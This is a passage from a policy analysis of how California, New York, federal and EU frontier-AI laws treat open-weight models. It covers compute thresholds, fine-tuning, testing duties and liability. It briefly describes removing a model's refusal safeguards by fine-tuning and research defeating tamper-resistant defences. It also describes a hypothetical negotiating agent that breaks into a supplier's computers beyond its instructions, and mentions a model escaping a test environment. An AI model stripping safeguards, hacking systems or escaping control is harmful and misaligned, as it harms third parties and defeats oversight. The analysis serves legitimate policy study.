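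When a model's training compute is close to a legal threshold, whether the base model is covered can depend on whether the law treats it and its tuned version as one model or two. On the lowest estimate, K3's pretraining ended just under the European threshold, and later training took the finished model over it. The distinction makes no difference in the EU, because the European Commission's guidelines treat everything a developer does after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the life of a single model. SB 53 has no such rule. It counts the compute used to make a given model, and reinforcement learning done after the base model was finished was not used to make it. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train a base model and 1.2 × 10^26 in total for the tuned version. The tuned version would make the company a frontier developer, but it could still plausibly publish the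 base model as one that the law does not cover.

The American definitions also leave open several questions that the European Commission settles in its annex. SB 53's list of compute to be counted covers the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention generating synthetic data. Since the list begins "shall include", a regulator could argue that other items belong on it. Even so, if a larger model used 0.5 × 10^25 FLOP to write the example model's training text, the developer would have a fair case in California for leaving that compute out, though the EU would count it.

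California's SB 53, however, may count compute used to make Moonshot's nine teacher models that the European rules appear to leave out. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model", and Moonshot made the teachers by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier version of its own model.

### Publishing weights as deployment

Many duties begin when a developer deploys a model, and SB 53 makes it hard to argue that posting weights for download isn't deployment. Under SB 53, a company deploys a frontier model when it gives anyone outside the company access to it "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". This definition fits an open release better than a chatbot, because customers of a closed model can use it and sometimes combine it with other software, but they would need the weights to copy it or modify it freely.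 The FRONTIER Act has the same wording, limited to interstate or foreign commerce.

Both definitions exempt sharing a model with a third party mainly so that the third party can help develop or evaluate it. A developer can therefore send weights to a testing institute before launch without this counting as deployment. A developer could try to stretch the exemption by publishing a base model under a research-only licence and calling every downloader an evaluator. That might work if only a fixed list of universities could download the model, but it would be hard to defend if anyone could, because the developer wouldn't know what most people wanted the model for.

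Companies often sell access to a model first and publish the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3. The July text of the FRONTIER Act defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary, and one of its examples is "releasing a model weight". Publishing the weights later can therefore count as a substantial modification even though the model is unchanged. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to write criteria for which changes qualify.

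The defined term also causes trouble in the bill's compute count, which includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other substantial modification". The bill's definition of that term covers releasing weights, which uses no training compute. The drafters presumably meant something closer to SB 53's "material modifications", which are changes to the model itself.

Neither text exempts open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they secure "nonpublic model weights", and the word "nonpublic" suggests that its drafters expected some covered models to have public weights. The EU AI Act requires less paperwork for open-source models unless they have systemic risk, so an open model loses this relief once its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

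Download sites and cloud companies also make models available to third parties. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act bind only developers. Hugging Face could therefore host a frontier model without becoming a frontier developer. SB 1047 would also have placed obligations on compute providers and auditors.

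### Older models and foreign developers

Anyone who "has trained" a frontier model meets that part of SB 53's definition of a frontier developer, no matter when the training took place. xAI trained Grok 3 with an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP before SB 53 became law, and it still counts as a frontier developer. Similarly, a single old model above 10^25 FLOP is enough to meet the compute half of SB 27's test.

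A law can require less for models that have already been released. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a company deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one, so a model already on Hugging Face when the law took effect doesn't need one. The FRONTIER Act would also cover older models, because a large developer's safety framework must apply to "each frontier model of such developer". The EU gave developers two years to comply for models that were on its market before August 2, 2025. These include Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

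If xAI published Grok 3's weights now, it could argue that SB 53 requires no new report. xAI has offered Grok 3 as a closed product since February 2025, so the model is not new, and publishing its weights unchanged does not obviously produce a "substantially modified version." That argument would be much weaker under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill names the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification.

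These definitions don't exempt foreign companies. SB 53 applies to a "person", wherever that person is, although California would have to show that the company had enough dealings with the state for its courts to hear the case. The FRONTIER Act covers entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce, which in American law includes trade between the United States and other countries. A Chinese developer that sells access to American customers fits that description, but one that only gives weights away could dispute whether that is commerce.

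Size tests can also count revenue earned abroad. SB 53 adds up the revenue of a developer and all its affiliates, without limiting it to sales in California or the United States, so the whole Alibaba group's revenue would count for Qwen. The FRONTIER Act is meant to do the same, but it defines an affiliate as a company that controls, or is controlled by, another "through an intermediary". Read literally, this leaves out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly. SB 53 avoids the problem with the words "directly or indirectly".

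The EU AI Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Even if the developer's licence clearly excludes Europe, the model may still come under the law. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a system and sells that system in the EU counts as the model's provider. The exclusion therefore moves the duties from the original developer to that company, which knows much less about how the model was made.

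### Whether a fine-tuner inherits the base model's compute

Suppose a startup downloads the example model and trains it further on legal documents, using 2 × 10^23 FLOP. This takes about 140,000 H100-hours at 40% of top speed and costs about $350,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 an hour. The original developer used 90 times as much compute. Has the startup made a frontier model, and is the startup a frontier developer?

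Under SB 53, the compute used to train a model "shall include computing for the original training run" and for any later reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

Read on its own, this sentence supports a cumulative reading, in which all of the base model's compute counts toward the fine-tuned model's total. The startup is a developer that has fine-tuned a preceding foundation model, and that model had an original training run. The words "a preceding foundation model" do not require the startup to have trained that model itself.

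Read more narrowly, "the developer" means the same company that carried out the original training run and then improved its own model. The sentence would then serve only to stop a company from training a model in several stages and claiming that each stage alone was below the threshold.

For the startup, the definition of a frontier developer matters more than either reading. It requires that "the person has used, or intends to use" enough compute on the model to meet the specification, and a startup whose fine-tuning took 2 × 10^23 FLOP has not itself used 10^26. If inherited compute were enough, this clause would be almost redundant, and courts try to avoid readings that make a clause redundant. The specification does count the original training run, which supports the opposite reading, but it is hard to say that a startup "used" compute that another company paid for a year earlier. The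 better view is that fine-tuning a frontier model may produce another frontier model without making the startup a frontier developer.

The FRONTIER Act lacks that clause. It defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the specification. That quantity could be the computing power the entity itself used or the total used to train the model. If fine-tuning counts as training, the second reading would cover a startup that fine-tuned a model whose total exceeds the threshold. The rules that the bill requires the Under Secretary to write concern safety frameworks, outside evaluators, modifications, procedures and thresholds, and none of them clearly settles which reading applies. Adding "by that entity" after "computing power" would limit the quantity to what the entity itself used.

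Two other approaches set thresholds for fine-tuning itself. The EU's is a third of the original model's training compute. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a new covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The example model is far below 10^26 FLOP, so neither SB 53 nor the FRONTIER Act would cover the startup under any reading. The table therefore shows what would happen under each rule if a law set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

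| Counting rule | Startup's figure (FLOP) | Level that triggers coverage (FLOP) | Startup covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative | 1.82 × 10^25 | 10^25 | Yes, unless a size test excludes it |
| Startup's own compute | 2 × 10^23 | 10^25 | No, 50 times too small |
| EU one-third guideline | 2 × 10^23 | 6 × 10^24 | No, 30 times too small |
| SB 1047's fine-tuning rule | 2 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^25 | No, 150 times too small |

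SB 1047's figure accompanied a threshold of 10^26. The proportional figure for a threshold of 10^25 would be 3 × 10^24, and the startup would still fall short of it by a factor of 15.

Under cumulative counting, the startup would have been covered even if it had spent only $350 on fine-tuning, because the base model's training compute was already over the threshold. Moonshot has not said how many tokens it used to train K3, so a company fine-tuning K3 under a cumulative rule would have to estimate Moonshot's compute to find out whether the law applied to it. Under the European guidelines, a company that cannot find out or estimate the compute used to train a model with systemic risk instead compares its own compute with a third of the 10^25 threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

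Cumulative counting still has an advantage, because it can cover a model whose training is split between companies. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and passes it to another, which trains it with 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, but neither company used more than 10^26, so neither is a frontier developer if only its own compute counts. Common ownership might not change this, because SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act combine affiliates' revenue or spending but do not mention combining their compute. The EU guideline gives sensible results in both examples. The second company used as much compute as the first, which is three times the level at which it takes on a provider's duties, while the startup is far below that level.

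If the startup wasn't covered, SB 1047 would often have made the original developer responsible for the startup's model, because the developer's duty of care extended to versions that other people made with less than the fine-tuning threshold. This would have protected startups, but it worried companies that published weights, since they would have been responsible for modifications they could neither see nor prevent. SB 53's coverage definition has no equivalent provision.

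### Sacks's objection

The venture capitalist David Sacks, whom President Trump chose as his AI and crypto adviser in 2024, criticized the lower threshold soon after Anthropic's draft leaked. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but warned that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage startups.

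For now, this claim is wrong about startups that train their own models from scratch. A run of 10^25 FLOP takes about seven million H100-hours at 40% of top speed. At $2.50 an hour, that costs $17.5 million, not counting failed experiments or salaries. Some well-funded startups can pay that, but most have no reason to, because they can rent or download a better model.

Sacks did say "eventually", and training a model above a fixed compute threshold does get cheaper over time. If the price of computation fell by 30% a year, the same run would cost about $3 million in five years. Many more companies could then train a model above 10^25 FLOP, and such a model would be well behind the frontier.

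The objection is strongest for startups that fine-tune open-weight models. If a law set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, counted compute cumulatively and had no size test, a company of five people that fine-tuned Kimi K3 over a weekend would very probably count as a frontier developer. Such startups are common, so the claim that the law would cover "most of Silicon Valley" would not be much of an exaggeration for startups. An American regulator could also enforce the law against them much more easily than against Moonshot if they were based in the US. But the law would need all three features to have this effect. Counting only the startup's own compute, or adopting the one-third guideline, would prevent it.

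The other remedy is a size test. In July 2025 the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed adding a $100 million annual revenue threshold to SB 53 "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", and the final law set it at $500 million. SB 27 uses a spending threshold instead, so a startup that spends less than $1 billion a year on frontier research is outside its research limits even if it trains a model above 10^25 FLOP.

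Revenue alone is a poor measure of who is at the frontier, though, because it includes sales unrelated to AI and excludes money from investors. Under a cumulative rule with a $500 million revenue test, a supermarket chain that fine-tuned K3 to answer customers' questions would be a large frontier developer, while a lab with billions from investors and no sales would not. A test based on AI spending would classify both companies correctly.

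The FRONTIER Act's sponsors say they have met the objection. In the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Representative Scott Franklin of Florida says the bill covers only the handful of companies developing the most powerful models and leaves startups alone, because it ties coverage to substantial investment in AI research and development. This is true of the two upper tiers but not of the lowest, which has no spending test. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts roughly five companies in the top tier. In the lowest tier, the price of 10^26 FLOP, about $175 million on the same assumptions, protects startups only if courts and regulators don't count inherited compute.

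Lifland and colleagues, who advised a co-sponsor of SB 27, worry by contrast that the same 10^25 FLOP line will cover too little. A company could avoid the bill's limits by doing its research with models trained just below the line, which may already be better than larger models from several months earlier. It could also keep its spending on models above the line under $1 billion. They recommend removing or revising the exemption for smaller models.

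An adjustable threshold would address Sacks's warning about what will "eventually" happen, provided a regulator raises it. Raising it in step with the largest training runs would keep the number of covered companies small. It would also exempt increasingly capable models from the law, which is what Lifland and colleagues fear. Anthropic has said it will revise its draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*), but as the title indicates, the pressure came from people who thought the bill too weak.

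Size tests are less likely to exempt the companies that publish the largest open-weight models. Amazon, Meta, Google and Nvidia all have revenue far above any figure in these bills and spend heavily on AI, so coverage of their open models depends almost entirely on the compute threshold. Moonshot is harder to classify, because a startup with a popular model could pass the compute threshold years before it passed a revenue or spending test in the billions.

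## Checking which legal duties an open release can meet

A law can cover an open-weight model without stopping anyone from publishing it. Most duties in current laws and drafts require a company to write, test or report something, which it can do whether its weights are public or secret. A few duties depend on the developer controlling the model after release, which it can no longer do once people have downloaded the weights. Duties to pass a test or obtain approval are harder to classify, because the same open model could pass one version of a test and fail another.

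### Frameworks, reports, audits and whistleblowers

California, New York and Illinois have all passed frontier AI laws. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, says these laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. CSIS found much the same duties in the other state and international rules it compared, most of which also protect whistleblowers.

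A developer uses its safety framework to explain which catastrophic risks it looks for, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. None of this requires closed weights. A developer could write, for example, that it will publish a model only if hostile fine-tuning cannot make it useful for building biological weapons. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, so such a promise could later block a release. But the developer chooses whether to make that promise, and can later change it if it publishes its reasons.

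Publishing transparency reports is probably easier for open developers than for closed ones. Moonshot published a long technical report on Kimi K3, and anyone with enough hardware can check some of its claims by running the model.

Incident reporting is also easy to comply with, though the reports may be of little use. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. A closed developer may find such incidents in its own server logs, but an open developer will usually hear of them from a victim, a security firm or the news, if at all. An open developer could therefore comply fully while reporting almost no incidents.

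The July text also has a drafting problem, because it counts "loss of control" of a model as an incident even if nobody is hurt but doesn't define the phrase. Under a literal reading, a company that publishes its model's weights gives up control of the model and would have to report the release as an incident. The drafters presumably meant a model that breaks out of a test environment, and a one-sentence definition could say so. State laws avoid the problem because they generally require actual harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in its comparison of those laws with the June draft.

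Open developers can also hire auditors. The July text requires an annual independent audit of large developers and continuing assessment of very large ones. According to Hashim and colleagues, a White House group called the SI Force has already given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Publishing a model's weights does not make it any harder for an auditor to check whether the company ran the tests it promised and whether managers read the results.

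An audit becomes more demanding if the auditor must also judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Obernolte's office lists "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation" among the defined terms of the June draft. The auditor's judgment of an open model's safeguards depends on whether the auditor assumes they will stay in place.

The June draft included whistleblower protection and the July text left it out. This makes no difference to open release, because the protection concerns employees and not how a company distributes its models.

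### Tests, standards and approval

A duty to hand over a model for testing before release can delay the release but does not prevent it. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a compulsory testing programme in the Department of Energy, described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. If testing took 60 days from a model's launch, a developer that had planned to publish the weights 12 days after launch, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, would publish them about seven weeks late.

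The SAFE AI Act would go further, according to Hashim and colleagues, by placing government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before deployment, even internal deployment. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

What the standards require matters more to open developers than who sets them. A process standard might require a company to run certain tests, repair certain faults and keep records, which any developer can do. An outcome standard might require that a model give no useful help to someone planning a cyberattack. An open developer might meet that standard at release by training the model to refuse such requests, then fail it a day later because a stranger had fine-tuned the model to remove its refusals.

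Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported in September that some senators were considering a looser rule, a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could request proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. An open developer could offer its test results and its work on safeguards as proof, but an official could reply that the reasonable step for a model this capable was to keep the weights closed. The phrase "reasonable steps" supports either position, so a developer might not know which one applied until after it had released the weights.

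The definition of catastrophic risk can also affect open models more than closed ones. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that state laws count only deaths, injuries or damage from a single incident, and that the June federal draft dropped this limit. The July text restored it. Without the limit, harms caused by unconnected users of an open model could be added together. If 60 of a model's thousands of users each used it to seriously injure one person, the total would exceed the July text's figure of 50 deaths or serious injuries, although no single event was a catastrophe.

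The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Schiff announced the bill on December 3 in a statement carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime that would in effect make the Trump administration's current practice official. Like the FRONTIER Act, the bill relies on independent verification organisations to assess the models.

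A licensing rule could stop open releases even if its text treated open and closed models alike, because officials have good reason to be more cautious with open weights. A regulator can approve a closed model, watch how people use it and withdraw the approval if something goes wrong. Approval of an open model is permanent in practice, and the regulator has to allow for fine-tuning methods that nobody has invented yet. The public will also blame an official far more readily for approving a model that does harm than for refusing one that would have been harmless.

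An open developer that feared lawsuits might prefer to publish under a licence, if the government's approval counted in its favour in court.

The effect on people who fine-tune open models depends on whether each new version needs its own approval. If it does, and the base model's training compute counts toward the new version's total, a small company would need a federal licence to publish a version adapted to legal documents. The base model's developer could still publish it, but would have much less reason to.

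#### Emergency orders and courts

The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but its July text lets the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary can renew the order only on a fresh finding. If a final order followed a provisional one, the developer of an unpublished model would wait 135 days. Many estimates put the lag between open and closed models at about that long, so even a temporary order could make a release much less valuable.

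Anthropic's draft makes it harder to block a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As Hashim explains, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of not blocking the model.

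This is the easiest federal draft for an open developer to satisfy. Outside evaluators would assess the developer's models, but the evaluators could certify themselves, and Commerce could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits. The instruction to consider harm to users would also help a developer if many hospitals and small firms run its model on their own machines.

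A court may rule too late to stop an open release. If it takes two months to decide, it can still stop a closed model, but the developer of an open model may have published the weights in the first week. To prevent that, the government would need to learn of the release in advance and ask for a temporary order. American judges grant these orders partly to prevent irreversible harm, and publishing dangerous weights fits that description well.

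### Whether evaluators should remove the safeguards

Suppose a safety standard allows a model to complete at most 20% of a set of hazardous biology tasks. As published, an open model refuses most of them and completes 5%. After someone undoes its refusal training, it completes 45%, and after further training on hazardous material it completes 55%. The model passes only if the evaluator tests it as published.

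A closed model with the same underlying abilities could also score 5% with safeguards and 45% without, but outsiders could use only the safeguarded version unless they stole the weights or found a way around the safeguards. A single legally required test procedure would therefore not suit both kinds of release. Testing every model as users first receive it would understate the danger of the open model, and testing every model with its safeguards removed would overstate the danger of the closed one.

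Open developers have a fair argument that tests should apply to the version they published. Someone who strips out the safeguards makes a different version and may be committing a crime by using it. No developer can predict everything that others will do with a model. The test also becomes arbitrary if evaluators can keep training the model until it fails.

A safety test is supposed to estimate what the public will be able to do once a model is released. Publishing the weights lets people use the model with or without its safeguards, so testing it only with them leaves out the abilities that worry the government most. For open models, it seems better to require testers to first remove any safeguards that an attacker could cheaply remove.

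Such a rule would need to limit how much effort an evaluator puts into making the model dangerous, for instance to 1% of the model's training compute. For the example model, that is 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, or about $316,000 at the chip price and efficiency assumed earlier. Testing up to that limit would cover what many criminals and small groups could do, but not a state with its own AI programme, which could probably train a dangerous model without help.

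Some developers publish a base model alongside the finished one. The base model has not yet had refusal training, so it usually has little refusal behavior to remove. It may fail a hazard test that the finished model passes, even if the evaluator tests both exactly as published. Or it may pass only because it follows instructions poorly, and then become much better at the hazardous tasks after a little fine-tuning. A standard written for chatbots could therefore stop the release of a base model but allow the release of the chatbot made from it.

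An evaluator could also compare the model with what is already public. If another open model completes 44% of the hazardous tasks without its safeguards, publishing one that completes 45% adds little danger. A rule based on this comparison would allow most open releases, but small increases would accumulate. Ten releases, each two points above the last, would raise the public level from 44% to 64%, though no single release would look important. Comparing every new model with those available on a fixed date would prevent this, although the rule would become stricter each year.

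OpenAI used both methods before it published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. It trained a copy of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The copy was weaker than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. It was slightly better than other open models at some biology tasks but did not greatly extend what open models could do. An open developer can therefore pass a test with the safeguards removed, at least when its model is well behind the best closed ones.

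#### How long safeguards last

Anyone with the weights can often undo ordinary refusal training easily, so researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. It is hard to show that one works. In a paper presented in 2025, researchers from Princeton University and Google DeepMind re-examined two such methods and found that small changes to the attack, such as shuffling the training examples, could defeat defences that had looked strong in the original tests. If a law accepted a developer's own evidence of durability, its effectiveness would depend on whether the developer had thought of the right attacks.

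Leaving hazardous material out of the training data has worked better. In August 2025, researchers from EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 6.9-billion-parameter models whose training data they had filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models resisted up to 300 million tokens of further training on that subject, far more than earlier methods had withstood, and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They could still use hazardous information if a person or a search tool supplied it in the prompt.

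Processing 300 million tokens with a model of that size takes about 1.2 × 10^19 FLOP by the formula for training compute. That is about nine H100-hours, which would cost $22 at the price assumed earlier. Collecting the right text would be much harder than paying for the chips, so the result is still useful, but it does not show that filtering would stop a well-funded group. Kimi K3 also has about 400 times as many total parameters, and a larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the data left after filtering.

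Filtering training data works better for biology than for hacking. A developer can leave out a narrow body of knowledge about pathogens without much harm to the rest of the model. But finding a flaw in a program takes largely the same skills as writing and repairing one, and programming is among the main reasons people use these models. So an open developer might be able to meet a strict biology standard through filtering, but a strict hacking standard would probably become impossible to meet as open models improved at programming.

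### Duties that assume control of every copy

A developer cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded, so any duty to shut down or recall a model needs to state whose copies it covers. SB 1047's shutdown clause raised this problem in 2024. The EU AI Act also lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but a provider of open weights can only withdraw the model from its own website and cannot recall it from users.

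If the Secretary used the FRONTIER Act's emergency power to order a developer to stop deploying a published model, the developer could comply by ending its own service and downloads. But it could not comply with an order to ensure that nobody used the model. The July text sets penalties of up to $10 million per violation and treats each day as a separate violation, so 30 days of noncompliance could cost $300 million. A court would probably hesitate to punish a company for failing to do the impossible, but the company's lawyers might still advise against publishing.

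The developer of a closed model can repair a fault overnight, and every customer then uses the repaired version. The developer of an open model can publish new weights and warn people about the old ones, but many will keep using the old weights because they have built products on them or because they like the fault. A law can therefore reasonably require developers of open models to offer a correction, but not to correct every copy.

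The developer of an open model also cannot monitor everyone who uses it. It can watch its own service, and its licence can require other companies that host the model to report serious misuse, but it cannot observe people who run the model at home. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, allows for this by listing many ways to monitor a model after release, including user feedback, incident report forms, and watching public forums and software repositories. An open developer can use all of these methods, but it could not meet a rule that required it to verify each user's identity or record each conversation.

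A duty to keep weights secret would conflict most directly with open release. CSIS found that nearly all the frameworks it examined require developers to protect models against unauthorised access. Most drafters have avoided a conflict by limiting the duty to weights that haven't been released. Under SB 53, large developers must describe how they secure "unreleased" weights, and the FRONTIER Act uses the word "nonpublic". The EU's code of practice ends the security commitment once the developer makes the weights publicly available. A developer must still guard the weights until release, which protects its own plans as well as the public.

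Hashim praises the provisions on company security in Anthropic's draft. Provisions like these would effectively ban open release if they applied to the weights of every covered model, including published ones, but would not affect it if they applied only to weights the developer had not published.

Whether an open release can meet another duty in the SAFE AI Act depends on how widely the duty applies. The act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities. CAISI could also require the company to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight", as Hashim and colleagues quote the act. These powers are meant to control AI systems that do AI research inside companies. An open developer can supervise its own research, but it could not guarantee human oversight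 at every business that runs its model.

### Liability for fine-tuned versions

According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Suppose a delivery company downloads an open model, fine-tunes it to negotiate with suppliers and gives it access to email and the web. The model breaks into a supplier's computers to find the lowest price the supplier will accept. Neither the delivery company nor the original developer wanted this, and the supplier sues both.

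The word "unintended" probably makes the clause narrower than critics fear. On a natural reading, the clause covers models that go beyond their instructions, and deliberate misuse falls under other law. A criminal who tells a model to break into a bank, for example, intends the result. But a court could also read "unintended" from the developer's point of view, and the clause would then cover the break-in because the developer did not intend it. The bill would need to specify whose intention counts.

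It is also unclear whose model it was after the delivery company had fine-tuned it. Under a model statute drafted in 2025 by Dean W. Ball, a former White House AI adviser, anyone who fine-tunes a model or otherwise substantially modifies its weights is the developer of the modified version. The delivery company would be responsible for its own version, and Moonshot or Amazon for the original. Ball's draft also defines four ways of providing a model, including releasing its weights for download, so a legislature that borrowed his definitions could set different duties for each.

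His rule protects open developers but can be hard on the people who use their models. The delivery company may have changed the model very little and may know almost nothing about how it was trained. If the model already tended to break into computers when the company got it, making the company pay gives the original developer no reason to remove that tendency. SB 1047's duty of care had the opposite fault, because it would often have fallen on the original developer.

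American product-liability law offers a middle course. The maker of a component is generally liable if the component was defective, or if the maker took a substantial part in designing the finished product and that caused the defect. Under this rule, the original developer would be liable if the unmodified model would also have broken into the supplier's computers, and the delivery company would be liable if its fine-tuning had caused the behaviour. Anyone with a copy of the original weights could help determine who is liable by running the same task on both versions. This is easier with an open model than with a closed one that the developer has since changed.

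Even a fair rule would cost open developers more than closed ones. Imagine that 50,000 businesses use a model and that each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing a $10 million claim against its developer. The developer can expect five claims a year, totalling $50 million. A closed developer can add $1,000 to each customer's annual bill, watch for dangerous behaviour and cut off careless customers. An open developer does not bill the businesses that use its model and usually does not know who they are.

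A developer's licence could require businesses to reimburse the developer for any damages it has to pay, but a small company that causes a $10 million loss may go bankrupt. The developer could buy insurance if an insurer were willing to cover a product with an unknown number of users. It could also publish the weights and accept the cost, which Amazon or Nvidia could easily afford. Liability could make open release a bad decision for a company with little money, but it does not make release impossible, as a duty to keep the weights secret would.

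### Whether the SAFE AI Act would end open release

The table lists the main duties in the four federal drafts. The reports, audit and penalties listed for the FRONTIER Act come from its July text. Representative Trahan's revision keeps a power to block models and still sets no binding safety standards.

| Draft | Duty | Can an open release meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Publish a framework, report incidents, undergo audits | Yes |
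| FRONTIER Act | Obey an emergency order to suspend a model | Yes before publication; afterwards only for the developer's own copies |
| Anthropic's draft | Have outside evaluators assess the model | Yes |
| Anthropic's draft | Obey a court order that blocks a model | Yes before publication; afterwards only for the developer's own copies |
| MONITOR Act | Obtain approval before release | Depends on the test and on any conditions that continue after release |
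| SAFE AI Act | Let government evaluators test the model | Yes, possibly with a delay |
| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards | Depends on whether evaluators remove the safeguards |
| SAFE AI Act | Limit capability growth and keep human oversight | Yes for the developer's own work, not for other people's |
| SAFE AI Act | Pay for a model's unintended actions | Yes, but the developer cannot control the cost |

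None of the SAFE AI Act provisions that Hashim and colleagues describe bans publishing weights or requires a developer to recall them. Jacob Robinson, a critic of the bill, argues that it would end open weights. If it did, it would have to be through its safety standards, the Secretary's power to block models, and liability.

That could happen in a few steps. CAISI sets a limit on how much help a model may give with hacking. Its evaluators remove the safeguards from open models before testing them, since anyone could. Open models reach the abilities of today's best closed models within months and exceed the limit. Filtering the training data does not help much, because the developer wants a model that is good at programming. The Secretary then blocks each new leading open model, while closed models with the same abilities pass because their safeguards stay in place. A developer whose model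 passed would still face legal claims over what other people's copies did.

Each step in Robinson's argument is plausible, but the most important one depends on the choice of standard, which the bill leaves to officials. If they adopted a process standard, or compared each new model with those already public, most open releases would continue. Models below the bill's coverage threshold would be unaffected whichever standard they chose. Robinson's conclusion is therefore too strong for open weights in general, but much more convincing for the few most capable open models, especially if the standard covers hacking.

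Mike Masnick made a similar complaint about Anthropic on Techdirt in July 2026. Anthropic had said it opposed a ban on open-weight models, and he replied that it wanted to ban everything that made them good. A condition can work as a ban if no open model can meet it. But the condition may not apply to weaker models, so whether it amounts to a ban depends on which models it affects and how much they matter.

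The SAFE AI Act's sponsors did not mention open weights when they announced their outline on November 19, but their general defence of the bill applies to this objection. In a statement published by Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, Representative Celeste Maloy said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use. Open developers can do that, but it can make a difference only if they do it by the time they publish the weights. Jacobs described the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose a serious and immediate danger. Representative Don Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text from experts, so they could still add a rule for open models.

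Supporters can also accept part of Robinson's prediction and defend the outcome. They would say the law is meant to block the publication of a model that would give attackers substantial help once someone removed its safeguards. Critics can answer that the same model also helps defenders, and that a government test of danger alone would not count this benefit. The two sides would then disagree about how much danger justifies a refusal, a question the bill leaves to CAISI and the Commerce Secretary.

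Most of the bill's measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the emergency power would begin almost immediately. Hashim and colleagues consider the delay the bill's biggest problem. If Congress passed the bill in mid-2027, the standards would apply from around the end of 2028. In the central projection given earlier, open models would have passed 10^26 FLOP a year before that, and nobody could withdraw the ones already published.

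## What developers did where compute thresholds took effect

Compute thresholds have applied to AI developers in the EU since August 2025 and in California since January 2026, so there is now some behaviour to compare with the predictions. The best-known prediction was about a bill that never became law.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" before training a model above 10^26 FLOP. The early text defined this as stopping the model and all its copies on every computer in the custody or control of "a person", without saying which person. Read literally, that included copies strangers had downloaded, which developers of open-weight models cannot switch off.

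In June the drafters replaced "person" with the developer or the operator of a computing cluster. They also excluded models that people obtain under a licence offered to everyone on the same terms, which describes an ordinary open-weight licence. The version the legislature passed on August 29 covered only models and derivatives "controlled" by the developer, as the law firm Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill* explains. A similar change limited the duty to report safety incidents.

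Warnings about the bill continued anyway. Meta told Wiener in June that it would put open-source models at risk, partly because of the liability it placed on developers. In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li wrote in Fortune that the shutdown duty would make programmers reluctant to build on models that someone might switch off. By then the bill's text gave little support to that fear, at least for downloaded copies. Meta's worry about liability was harder to dismiss. Fenwick also noted that the amendments kept a duty to prevent "unsafe post-training modifications". It was unclear what would count as enough protection for weights that the public is meant to modify. Fenwick thought this uncertainty might hinder the release of powerful open models, but did not predict that releases would end.

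Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024, objecting mainly to its threshold. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might turn out to be just as dangerous.

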